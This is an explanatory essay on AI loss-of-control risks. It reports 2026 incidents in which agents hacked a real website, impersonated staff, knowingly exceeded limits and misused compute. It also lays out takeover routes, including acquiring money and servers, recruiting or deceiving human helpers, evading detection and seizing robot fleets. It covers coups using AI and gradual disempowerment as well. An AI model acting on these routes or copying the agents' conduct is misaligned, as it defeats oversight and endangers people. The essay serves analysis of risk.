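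Three days later, about 40 agents probed the live website of Epoch AI. A research company, Trajectory Labs, had asked them for the official answers to maths problems that didn't exist and had repeatedly told them never to give up. The agents resorted to hacking and posed as Epoch's staff, though nobody had told them to do either, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, which relays a report from BleepingComputer. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents noticed and went back to the real one. Trajectory Labs says the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this.

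It is hard to say how common such events are. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation, counted 11.3 reported incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, slightly more than the previous peak of 10.5 in March. News of the July attack may have led people to report more incidents. California has sued OpenAI over 80 alleged cases of "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Some suspicions prove wrong. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports speculation that a superintelligence had caused a string of American computer failures in November, but investigators traced them to ordinary faults such as a software bug and a router installation.

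### Which explanations the evidence supports

Mistaken or unclear instructions explain some of these cases. Gemini's rate of immediate compliance rose from 7 to 100 per cent when the wording changed, and some of Anthropic's models attacked real companies after being told that nothing was real. Better instructions and test set-ups should prevent many such cases.

Over-eager task completion is the explanation with the most support. It explains the resistance that stopped once the maths was done, the robot dog that kept patrolling, and the agents that kept attacking a test they could not pass. Instructions can make this over-eagerness worse, as when Trajectory Labs told its agents never to give up. But ExploitGym's agents persisted without such an order, so developers also have to teach agents when to stop.

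It is also well established that AI systems exceed their authorised limits, sometimes after acknowledging in writing that they are doing so. The most worrying thing the July attack revealed is that agents do this knowingly, because a rule can't protect anyone if an agent recognises it and carries on. Some agents refused, which shows that such rules have some effect, but there were too few of them to stop the attack.

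No test or incident has shown that an AI system has lasting aims of its own. The best evidence would be a model that kept working towards the same unrequested outcome across unrelated tasks, even when that meant neglecting the tasks themselves. The July agents shared an aim for several days, but it came from the test they were all taking. Their training had given them habits, such as cheating when stuck and joining in with other agents. Such habits can do great damage even without a plan behind them. The October email scripts are harder to explain, since no task called for them, but a single case that the system's own developer can't explain is weak evidence of a hidden purpose.

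Few people with full access to a company's records have yet looked for signs that its AI systems intend to resist control. In November, OpenAI gave four outside organisations access to its internal systems. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that one of them, Apollo Research, will spend four months checking, among other things, whether models have tried to undermine their developers during internal use. He objects that the access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Apollo will also have to deal with models that can tell when they are being tested, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra.

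## How AI could seize power, with or without robots

An AI system trying to take control could start without robots, by earning money, breaking into other computers and paying people to do physical work. Robots would matter more later, when the system had to hold buildings against soldiers or manage without human workers. Nobody can test a whole takeover, but researchers have measured how well AI systems can persuade people and break into computer networks, which are two of the skills a takeover would need.

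### The argument that bodies can wait

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, made an early version of the argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog, Cold Takes. He leaves motives aside and asks what would happen if a great many AI systems, each about as capable as a skilled person working from home, tried together to overthrow humanity. He compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who could reach the earth only through the internet, and who would be a serious threat even if none of them could ever land.

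The argument relies on numbers rather than superhuman intelligence. Training an AI system takes far more computing than running it, so a company that has just trained one can run a great many copies on the same chips. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ calculations and that each copy needs 10¹⁴ a second. The chips that trained the system could then run it for

$$\frac{10^{30}\ \text{calculations}}{10^{14}\ \text{calculations a second}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 317\ \text{million years}$$

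Karnofsky estimates that this much computing power could run about 300 million copies of the system for a year, equal to 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers. His two inputs are rough guesses for a system built around 2036, and if either is wrong by a factor of ten, so is the number of copies. The copies may also share the same blind spots, so 300 million of them might achieve less than 300 million different people would.

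A more recent version, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Soares, tells the story of an AI system called Sable that escapes its developer's control, raises money and finds people to act for it. Robots take over the physical work later. Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on intelligence than on numbers. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can't predict the moves but can predict who will win, and they expect the same of a contest between people and a far more intelligent machine. This makes their version hard to test, because the machine could always get around an obstacle with a move nobody predicted. Karnofsky's version is easier to check, since it depends on an AI system getting resources, human help, influence over infrastructure or weapons, and a way to keep its power afterwards.

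### Money and computers

An AI system acting against its owners would need computers that nobody was about to switch off. Karnofsky suggests human allies could rent servers and buy property for it, so that its headquarters would officially belong to people and look like an ordinary business. It might also stay on its developer's servers and fake evidence that it was doing useful work. OpenAI's agents came close to this in July 2026, when they spent days using the company's computers for an unauthorised project, but they were trying to beat a test rather than build up funds.

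How fast such a system could grow depends on its profits. Suppose each copy costs $1,000 a month to run and earns $1,500, all of which is spent on running copies the next month. A hundred copies would become about 13,000 in a year. If each copy earned only $900, the hundred would shrink to 28.

Runaway copies of an AI might earn little from honest work, because they would compete with millions of lawful copies selling the same skills, and competition pushes prices down towards the cost of running a copy. Theft would earn more but attract police. The most capable models also need large numbers of specialised chips, most of which are in data centres whose owners know who is paying for them.

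Strict limits on AI would remove much of that competition. If people used only a small part of the world's computing power for advanced AI, a single escaped system could find plenty of cheap capacity elsewhere. Karnofsky quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who calls this "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." A limit on the number of AI systems therefore has to include some control over who can rent computers.

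### Human help

An AI without a body needs people to sign leases, install equipment and open doors. It could hire some of them for ordinary-looking jobs without telling them who they were working for. It would have to persuade, deceive or threaten others.

The best measurements of persuasion come from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, or at Oxford University. They analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI system or a person for about 14 minutes, and rated the position again. The researchers did not tell participants which they were talking to. A control group chatted with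 an AI system about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had good reason to try hard. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. In a later experiment, 43 of them spent another eight hours practising against the AI that had beaten them and studying what it would have said in their place. They still trailed it by 4.1 points.

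The AI systems seem to have won mainly by saying more. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI systems write short messages at human speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart. A dishonest AI system would therefore lose little persuasive power by making things up, at least in a short conversation with a stranger.

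The last experiment measured behaviour by letting participants donate part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average, and people who had talked to professional fundraisers gave 6.6 pence more.

When the researchers went back to 2,782 of the participants in the opinion experiments five to ten months later, most of the effect had faded. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation.

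These experiments are good evidence that AI can shift people's opinions in a chat they have agreed to have, but weak evidence that it could recruit accomplices, who would have to risk prison rather than £1 and stay loyal for months. The participants were also talking to strangers, and most people listen differently to a friend or colleague.

An AI system would not have to win over the average person. If one person in 10,000 would knowingly help it, it could find 100 helpers by approaching a million people. But if only one in 1,000 reported the approach, the authorities would receive 1,000 reports. Choosing targets carefully would improve these odds. Hiring people for innocent-looking jobs would draw even less attention, because they would have nothing to report.

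### Networks, infrastructure and weapons

AISI measures hacking ability with cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model tries to take over. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete success on The Last Ones, a 32-step range that AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of the same Anthropic model. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* described a much harder range.

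| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones: a small, weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower: an industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy: a company network with strong security | GPT-6 Astra, December | 11 of 11 completed |
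| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra, December | 12 of 12 |

Unlike the older ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted weaknesses. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts. That result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 per cent, which is still high. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours and $168 of computing, so an attacker could afford to try many networks at once.

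But the simulated company had no staff to notice the intrusion. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other limits of the test. The network was small, had no real users and, unlike most companies' networks, did not rely on cloud services. Its machines had automatic protection, but neither people nor AI responded to alarms. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

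AISI had switched off the safeguards that make OpenAI's public models refuse such work, so the result is less relevant to what an ordinary criminal could do with a ChatGPT account. It still applies fully to a takeover, which could begin inside a company where models run without those safeguards, as they did in OpenAI's July tests.

Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the results don't prove AI can break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

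Attacks outside the laboratory have so far been less inventive. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and AI mainly made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. In November an attack disrupted online services at the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British benefits and pensions. The prime minister said that AI tools appeared to have helped. Investigators have not named the culprits, and nobody has presented evidence that an AI system acted by itself.

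Controlling a country's infrastructure is also much harder than breaking into an office network. Cooling Tower is the range that comes closest to testing this, and the first version of Claude Mythos Preview failed it after getting stuck in the ordinary office computers. Even an intruder that reached a power grid would find it easier to switch off than to run. A long blackout would shut down an AI system's own data centres too, so threatening the grid would be useful only if the system had its own electricity supply or needed just a short interruption. Armed forces keep their most dangerous weapons off the public internet, so an AI system would need help from insiders or from a government that had already connected AI to its weapons.

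Karnofsky thinks governments and companies may well put AI systems in charge of vehicles, drones and business decisions if the systems are useful. A system could then gain influence over all of these without breaking into anything. The safeguard would be a human who has to approve important actions and has enough time and information to refuse.

### Keeping power once people notice

People who realised what was happening could cut power lines, disconnect data centres or bomb them. An AI system would therefore have to spread its copies over many sites, hide them, or make governments afraid to attack. Karnofsky compares an AI system that deters attack to a small country that stronger ones leave alone because they would lose too much by attacking it. He adds that people might see an AI headquarters gathering money and allies but disagree for a long time about how dangerous it was.

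This would be the hardest part to manage without robots. The system would still depend on the tens of millions of people who supply its electricity and chips, and it could not threaten them all as it might threaten a president. A system that stayed hidden, or that most people saw as a helpful adviser, would have less trouble keeping them at work than one that openly claimed to rule.

Today's AI systems are not close to doing all this. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the International AI Safety Report, which concluded that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The report came out in early 2026, before the July attack and the Zero Energy results, which show rapid progress at getting into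 systems but much less at carrying out a plan over months while people are looking for it.

### What robots would add

Human soldiers can refuse to fire on their neighbours, and hired guards can turn on their employer. An AI system with enough armed robots would not need their cooperation. It could also use robots to guard its data centres and replace its human workers one by one, until strikes and sabotage no longer threatened it.

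An AI system would not necessarily have to build robots, because it could take over ones that people had bought for protection. If an army had bought 100,000 robots that all took orders through the same software, whoever controlled that software would control the force. Karnofsky also imagines factories producing robots with hidden flaws that let AI systems take them over later.

In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI systems become far more intelligent than people by working on AI research, and they win the trust of the American government as advisers. People then build robot factories in special economic zones with lighter regulation, partly because they fear falling behind China. By then, the AI systems already steer most important decisions. They wait until there are enough robots to run the economy, then kill humanity with a biological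 weapon rather than a robot army.

In *AI 2027*, robots serve more to free AI from relying on people than to overpower them. The order of events fits Cotra's point that AI would have to manage without people before it killed them, but the speed is much more doubtful. Robots multiply faster in the scenario than Denain and Rivière think ordinary factories could produce them, so it depends on AI systems directing human workers and designing factories far better than people do.

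Real military robots are still tools of human armies. Weapons that choose their own targets have existed for decades in narrow roles, such as naval guns that shoot down incoming missiles. In Ukraine, some drones can steer themselves over the last stretch to a target that a pilot has picked, which helps when jamming cuts the radio link. Ground robots there have mostly carried supplies and wounded soldiers by remote control. In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade said it had captured a Russian position and taken prisoners using only drones and ground robots. But people planned that attack, steered the machines and repaired them afterwards.

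Holding a city for a year is much harder for robots than winning one battle. They would have to search buildings, tell fighters from bystanders, and get ammunition and spare parts without human help. Today's robots are far from this, since they need charging every few hours and can't yet clean a kitchen. Flying drones are cheaper and far more numerous, and they can kill or frighten people, but they can't repair a transformer or unload a truck. An AI system might therefore acquire a dangerous armed force well before it had the workers to maintain and supply it.

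### Coups by people with AI

A president, a general or the head of an AI company could also use AI to seize power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper from Forethought.

In the simplest case, a leader gives military and government work to AI systems that obey only him, so he no longer needs the consent of soldiers and officials. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also worry about secret loyalties. Somebody inside an AI company could train a system to serve one person while it appeared to serve everyone. If an army then bought it, the generals would not know whose orders it would follow in a crisis. The system might also pass on its loyalty to later systems it helped build. Finally, a handful of people could have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and weapons design.

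Hackenburg and colleagues describe a milder form of the same problem. If AI becomes the best persuader available, the companies that supply it could tilt political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

People could use AI systems to stage a coup even if the systems had no goals of their own. The usual answer to misalignment is to make AI more obedient, but that could make a coup easier. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want AI systems to refuse to help with coups, independent experts to check the systems for hidden loyalties, and several institutions to share access to the most capable ones.

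Such a coup seems likely to become possible before a takeover by AI alone. The leader would already have legal authority, money, soldiers and buildings, and would need AI only for what was missing. The main protection is that a robot army still needs people to maintain it. Technicians, like soldiers, could refuse to work, but the leader would have fewer of them to watch or threaten, and they might not learn what the robots had done until afterwards.

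### Why a seizure might fail

In a 2025 report, the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, examined how AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). The researchers found extinction possible but extremely difficult to bring about. They thought nuclear war and climate change were unlikely to cause it and considered pandemics a greater threat, as ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports. Michael Vermeer, who worked on the study, explains the reasoning in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*.

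Killing everyone is very hard. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of eight billion people would still leave 800,000 survivors, many of them in remote places. An AI system would have to find them while the industry it relied on was collapsing.

This is a strong argument against quick extinction, but it has little bearing on takeover, because an AI system can hold power over people who are still alive. RAND also thought that AI could do great damage if people gave it harmful aims, access to critical systems and the authority to make decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a much more intelligent system could find a method that RAND's researchers did not consider. That is possible, but it is weak evidence, since the same reply would apply to any study.

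#### Defenders with AI of their own

People would also have AI to help defend them. Over two weeks, AISI used leading models to search a test copy of its research platform for weaknesses. The models found several real ones, including a fault that would have let an intruder impersonate other users, and the staff fixed them. Defenders can study their own systems openly and repair them before anyone attacks, and they have far more computing power than an AI system in hiding.

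Defenders' greatest handicap is that they fix weaknesses slowly. Haigh advises organisations to fix them within hours rather than days and to disconnect old systems that nobody can update, but hospitals and power companies can't simply unplug machines they use every day. Attackers may also get good models soon after defenders do. In 2025, AI models that anyone can download and run were six to ten months behind the best ones in AISI's hacking tests. The gap had since narrowed, but AISI did not know whether that would hold for the newest models.

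A more basic objection is that the defending AI may not be on our side. A commenter on the forum post *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* points out that later AI systems must either be safe or face earlier ones that are safe enough to stop them. Karnofsky likewise thinks a balance of power between companies or countries would fail if their AI systems had more in common with each other than with us and joined forces.

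The most important open question about defence is whether AI systems would join each other in a revolt. The July attack showed that agents with the same training may cooperate against the rules, but it is weak evidence about systems from rival companies, which have different training and would have to trust each other not to defect. Buying defensive AI from more than one developer should therefore make a joint revolt less likely.

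#### The chance of being noticed

A long plan gives people many chances to discover it. If investigators had a 2 per cent chance each week of noticing a hidden AI operation, it would have an 85 per cent chance of staying hidden for eight weeks, but only a 12 per cent chance of staying hidden for two years. Building up money, allies and factories would take much longer than eight weeks, so a system that acted that quickly would have far fewer resources.

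Many AI systems could try to seize power. If each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be 63 per cent. But people learn from failed attempts. OpenAI tightened its controls after the July attack, and a system that tried the same approach would probably do worse.

Karnofsky accepts that there would probably be warning signs but doubts that they would be enough. In his scenario, most AI systems behave well while their numbers grow, and the few that cause trouble early don't persuade the world to stop using AI. He compares this with revolutions, in which people who have kept quiet for years start fighting within days once they think they can win. The comparison holds only if AI systems can recognise a good opportunity and hide their intentions until it comes. OpenAI's agents in July, by contrast,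 wrote down their plans and reasons as they went, although the company's staff still took more than a week to find them.

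## How people could lose control without a revolt

People could lose power to machines even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments, companies and cultures have served ordinary people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. People also steer these institutions on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate how much the need for people matters, because nobody has ever seen a society without it. If machines did the work, whoever ran a country or a company would have less reason to keep people content.

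### Wages and customers

In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60 per cent of the economy's output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of demand. Most people earn money by working and spend it on things they want, so companies make those things. You can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas wanted wages, and because you have your own wages to spend.

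If AI did the work, most of that money would go to the owners of the AI instead. A company that preferred human staff would struggle to compete, because people take years to train and their employers have to follow rules on minimum wages and safety that don't apply to software. Managers might also let AI choose suppliers and investments, because a company that waited for human approval could lose business to faster competitors. Young people might stop learning trades they expected machines to take over, and companies would then need the machines even sooner.

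Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe outcome. In the milder one, people get richer but have less and less influence over what the economy produces. Suppose that wages make up 60 per cent of all income and the owners of machines receive the other 40 per cent. If wages doubled while the owners' income grew twentyfold, the share going to wages would fall to

$$\frac{2 \times 60}{2 \times 60 + 20 \times 40} \approx 13\ \text{per cent}$$

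Most people would feel better off, but factories would mainly produce what their owners, or the owners' AI systems, ordered. In the severe version, demand from automated industry would raise the price of land and energy until people couldn't afford food and housing. This is hard to imagine at industry's current scale, but explosive industrial growth would create enormous demand for land and energy.

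### A government that stops living on wages

A hypothetical country has ten million workers who each earn $40,000 a year. Ten companies of equal size own most of the machines, and the government taxes wages and company profits at 25 per cent. Decades later, machines do nearly all the work.

| | People do most of the work | Machines do most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Total wages | 400 | 40 |
| Profits of the ten companies | 100 | 960 |
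| Tax on wages | 100 | 10 |
| Tax on profits | 25 | 240 |
| Share of revenue that comes from wages | 80% | 4% |
| Extra tax if wages rise by 10 per cent | 10 | 1 |
| Tax lost if one company moves abroad | 2.5 | 24 |

Suppose a training scheme costs $5 billion a year and raises wages by 10 per cent. At first it brings in $10 billion of extra tax, but later it brings in only $1 billion, so the finance minister has a reason to cancel it. Meanwhile, a single company that threatens to leave puts at risk more than twice as much revenue as the entire workforce pays in tax on wages, so ministers will probably address its concerns before those of workers.

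The government is also twice as rich as before. It could give each of the ten million people $10,000 a year and still have more left than it used to collect. But it would do this only if voters insisted or ministers were generous, because its revenue would no longer depend on how well people were doing.

Kulveit and colleagues argue from history that governments had good reason to build schools and extend political rights when they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. Even dictators have needed people to staff the police and army. AI could do much of this work, including the surveillance that lets a government stop a protest before it grows. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to draft laws that few citizens could understand without using AI themselves.

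States that live on oil revenue are the closest real comparison. Political scientists call them rentier states, a term Kulveit and colleagues take from Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani's 1987 book *The Rentier State in the Arab World*. Rulers who don't have to tax their people can ignore them more easily, and people who pay no tax take less part in politics. The rulers can also use oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal. Several Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous benefits but little say in government, which resembles the milder outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe.

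Oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can survive a change in where a government gets its money. But even the richest oil state needs human soldiers, police officers and clerks. A government with capable AI and robots might need very few of them, and could ignore its people more safely than any oil state can.

### Culture, and how one loss leads to another

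Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to mean beliefs and customs as well as art and media. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, which limited the harm they could do. A belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, recommend and repeat much of what people read, an idea could spread because it suits those systems, even if it harms people.

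Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and these texts ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. Sydney did little harm, and it was mostly people who spread it, because they found it entertaining. The episode shows that a machine's habits can pass through human culture into other machines, but this falls far short of a culture that no longer serves people.

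AI companions offer patience and affection that many people can't easily get from others, and some users already describe chatbots as close friends. Someone who gets news, advice and companionship from the same AI system may be slow to join a campaign against the company that runs it.

Influence in the economy, the state or culture can be used to gain influence in the other two, so the three may not keep each other in check. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape laws and public attitudes. A company that profits from replacing workers could use its profits in the same way to win rules that let it replace more.

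Attempts to fix one problem can make another worse. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everybody an income, people can still buy what they want, but they rely on the government for that income when it no longer depends on them. If voters let officials restrict manipulative AI content, those officials gain some control over what voters read about them.

### When robots take the manual jobs too

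If AI took over only office jobs, society would still need people to repair pipes, look after patients and build houses. Pay for this work might fall as former office workers competed for it, but a strike by electricians could still shut down a data centre. People would keep some of this power even if AI directed their work through an earpiece, but they would lose it if robots could do the same jobs.

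Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a robot-safety laboratory called Convergent Robotics, argue that robots would also make the change harder to reverse. Once machines do most of the physical work in an industry, their owners redesign the workplace around them, as they have in warehouses and ports. Alt and colleagues compare this with cities built for cars, which planners have struggled for decades to change back. A warehouse built for robots may have no lighting and aisles too narrow for a person, so nobody can take over when the robots stop. Humanoids might delay this because they are meant to fit places built for people, but an owner with no human staff has little reason to keep paying for stairs and heating.

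People would also forget how to do the work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), and Alt and colleagues extend her argument to whole societies. Designers automate the routine part of a job and leave a person to step in when something goes wrong. But people stay skilled through routine practice, and the cases left to them are the hardest ones. A crane operator who used to move a hundred containers a day, and now takes over twice a year, will be out of practice when the job is most difficult.

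Lee argued that AI systems would lack the unwritten knowledge of the people who run chip factories. But if machines ran those factories for thirty years, people would lack that knowledge instead, and there might be nobody left to teach the next operator.

Robots could concentrate economic power as well. Anyone can rent an AI model by the hour, but running a fleet of robots requires factories, spare parts and repair centres, which favours a few very large companies. Alt and colleagues worry that these companies would keep most of what the robots earned, while people did badly paid, insecure work that robots couldn't yet do.

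### Losing control when no machine gains it

People can also lose control without any machine gaining it, because staying in control takes enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. Chin and colleagues call this capacity "requisite variety". AI can create more problems than people can handle, for example by flooding courts with fake evidence or research journals with fake papers.

Suppose a court's experts can examine 50 pieces of evidence a week, and AI-generated fakes raise the number submitted each week from 40 to 400. The judges can no longer establish what happened, even though no AI system has any authority over the court. AI can also directly reduce people's ability to do necessary work. A company might dismiss its maintenance staff because it wrongly expects AI to replace them, then find that nobody can do the repairs.

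Neither case is an AI takeover, and gradual disempowerment might never lead to rule by machines on its own. But it could leave people open to a deliberate seizure of power, by humans or machines, because a society whose courts and repair crews no longer work would find it much harder to resist.

### What the employment figures show so far

If machines are making people less necessary, early signs could show up in employment. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month and found no sign of widespread job losses from AI. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026.

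Younger workers did worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the 40 per cent of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace:

$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 0.19$$

Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and the declines occurred mainly in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them.

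It is unclear how much of this AI caused. Economists at Google blamed interest rates for the earlier results, according to Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. But they acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they account for education and some of the differences began before ChatGPT.

The pattern is similar in France. *L'IA ne licencie pas (encore) les jeunes* (Bertheau, 2026) discusses a study in which permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3 per cent in the jobs most exposed to generative AI and by 7.5 per cent in the least exposed.

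*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no such damage in American survey data for June to August 2026. Unemployment among recent graduates was not unusually high for the summer, and it had not risen significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking did not change this result.

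Both American studies could be right. A graduate who can't find a job as a programmer may take a different job and never appear in the unemployment figures. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also say that surveys like the one Fairlie and Wu used are too imprecise to track small groups of workers.

These studies provide almost no evidence about political power. A 23-year-old who can't get a first office job can still vote, and the government still depends mainly on taxes from people who work. Kulveit and colleagues propose more relevant measures, such as labour's share of national income, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and how well voters can still influence policy. A lasting fall in the share of tax revenue that comes from wages would be much stronger evidence than slow hiring of graduates.

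### Could people stop it?

Voters could tax the owners of machines, reserve certain jobs for people or ban robot police. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments take care not to upset them, so political influence doesn't depend entirely on being useful to the economy. Kulveit and colleagues reply that such laws cost money and that countries that adopt them may fall behind those that don't, so they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. Pensioners are also a poor guide to a society in which almost nobody works, because today the police officers, soldiers and officials who carry out a government's orders are people with parents of their own. A government served by machines could ignore an election result at much less risk.

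Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people would resist losing their influence. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe how each loss leads to the next but leave out the strikes, protests and political movements that would counter it. People also act on what they expect, just as customers who fear that a sound bank will fail can make it fail by all withdrawing their money. Serious conflict over AI could therefore begin before machines can replace most workers.

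This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but we still don't know who would win. Workers have the best chance if they resist early, while employers and governments still need them. But early resistance could also frighten a government into automating its police sooner.

Humans might not stay in charge just because human shareholders own the machines. Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Owning the old sources of wealth did not guarantee control of the new ones. But the entrepreneurs were human, so the example is better evidence that power can move away from existing owners than that machines will end up with it.

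Economic history is the best reason for optimism about jobs. People kept working through earlier waves of automation and real wages rose, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute to the wide range of things people can do. When machines took over weaving or arithmetic, workers moved to tasks that machines couldn't do. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI may be able to do those tasks too. In their simplified model, wages rise while automation is partial, then collapse before it is complete. If that is right, rising wages over the next few years would not be evidence that the optimists are correct.

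Human work may also keep its value because customers want a person to do it. Many people would pay for a human nurse, priest or musician even if a machine were just as good. This could preserve a lot of jobs, some of them well paid, but it wouldn't preserve much bargaining power, because a strike by musicians, for example, can't shut down a power station.

In this scenario, no AI system has to want power or intend harm. Telling the machines to stop would be difficult because each one serves its own owner. A company's purchasing system picks the cheapest supplier, which employs nobody, and a ministry's planning system recommends closing a training college that no longer pays for itself. Both systems do their jobs well, but nobody has asked them to protect people's influence. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes a type of harm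 that comes from interactions like these and that nobody can trace to a single system.

Obedient AI could also help people defend themselves. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would represent people's interests in negotiations too fast or complicated for them to follow. But people would still have to agree on what to ask for, and the companies and governments that gained most from automation would have the most influence over that decision.

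## How robots are kept under human control

Most safeguards on today's robots protect people nearby. They limit how hard an arm can push, let somebody cut the power, or check a planned movement for danger. Few would help if a large fleet of robots came under the wrong control. In tests in late 2026, some AI models refused a dangerous request in a chat but carried it out when they controlled a robot.

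### Limits on force and speed

A robot that moves slowly and pushes weakly can't do much damage in a collision. The energy of a moving arm rises with the square of its speed, so an arm at half speed hits with a quarter of the energy. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes force limits for robots that work beside people without a fence. The limit for a steady push is 140 newtons on a hand, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, and 65 newtons on the face.

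Stronger robots work behind fences or stop when somebody crosses a light beam. Alt and colleagues note that most jobs where a robot has to touch things still require such barriers. A home robot can't work behind a fence, and one that lifts patients has to push much harder than 140 newtons. Barez suggests zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter, enforced by equipment that works even when the AI is wrong. That would prevent many blows, but a nursing robot has to enter those zones to touch its patients.

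A robot can also cause harm while staying within limits on its force and speed, for example by putting a kitchen knife in a child's toy box.

### Stop buttons

The emergency stop on a typical factory arm cuts power to the motors, and brakes lock the joints. The arm freezes, which is usually the safest thing it can do. A two-legged robot stays upright only by constantly correcting its balance, so it falls over if its motors lose power. If the centre of mass of a 70-kilogram humanoid drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases

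$$70 \times 9.8 \times 0.8 \approx 550\ \text{joules}$$

That is about the energy of a 7-kilogram bowling ball dropped from eight metres. The robot could land on a child or drop a patient it was carrying.

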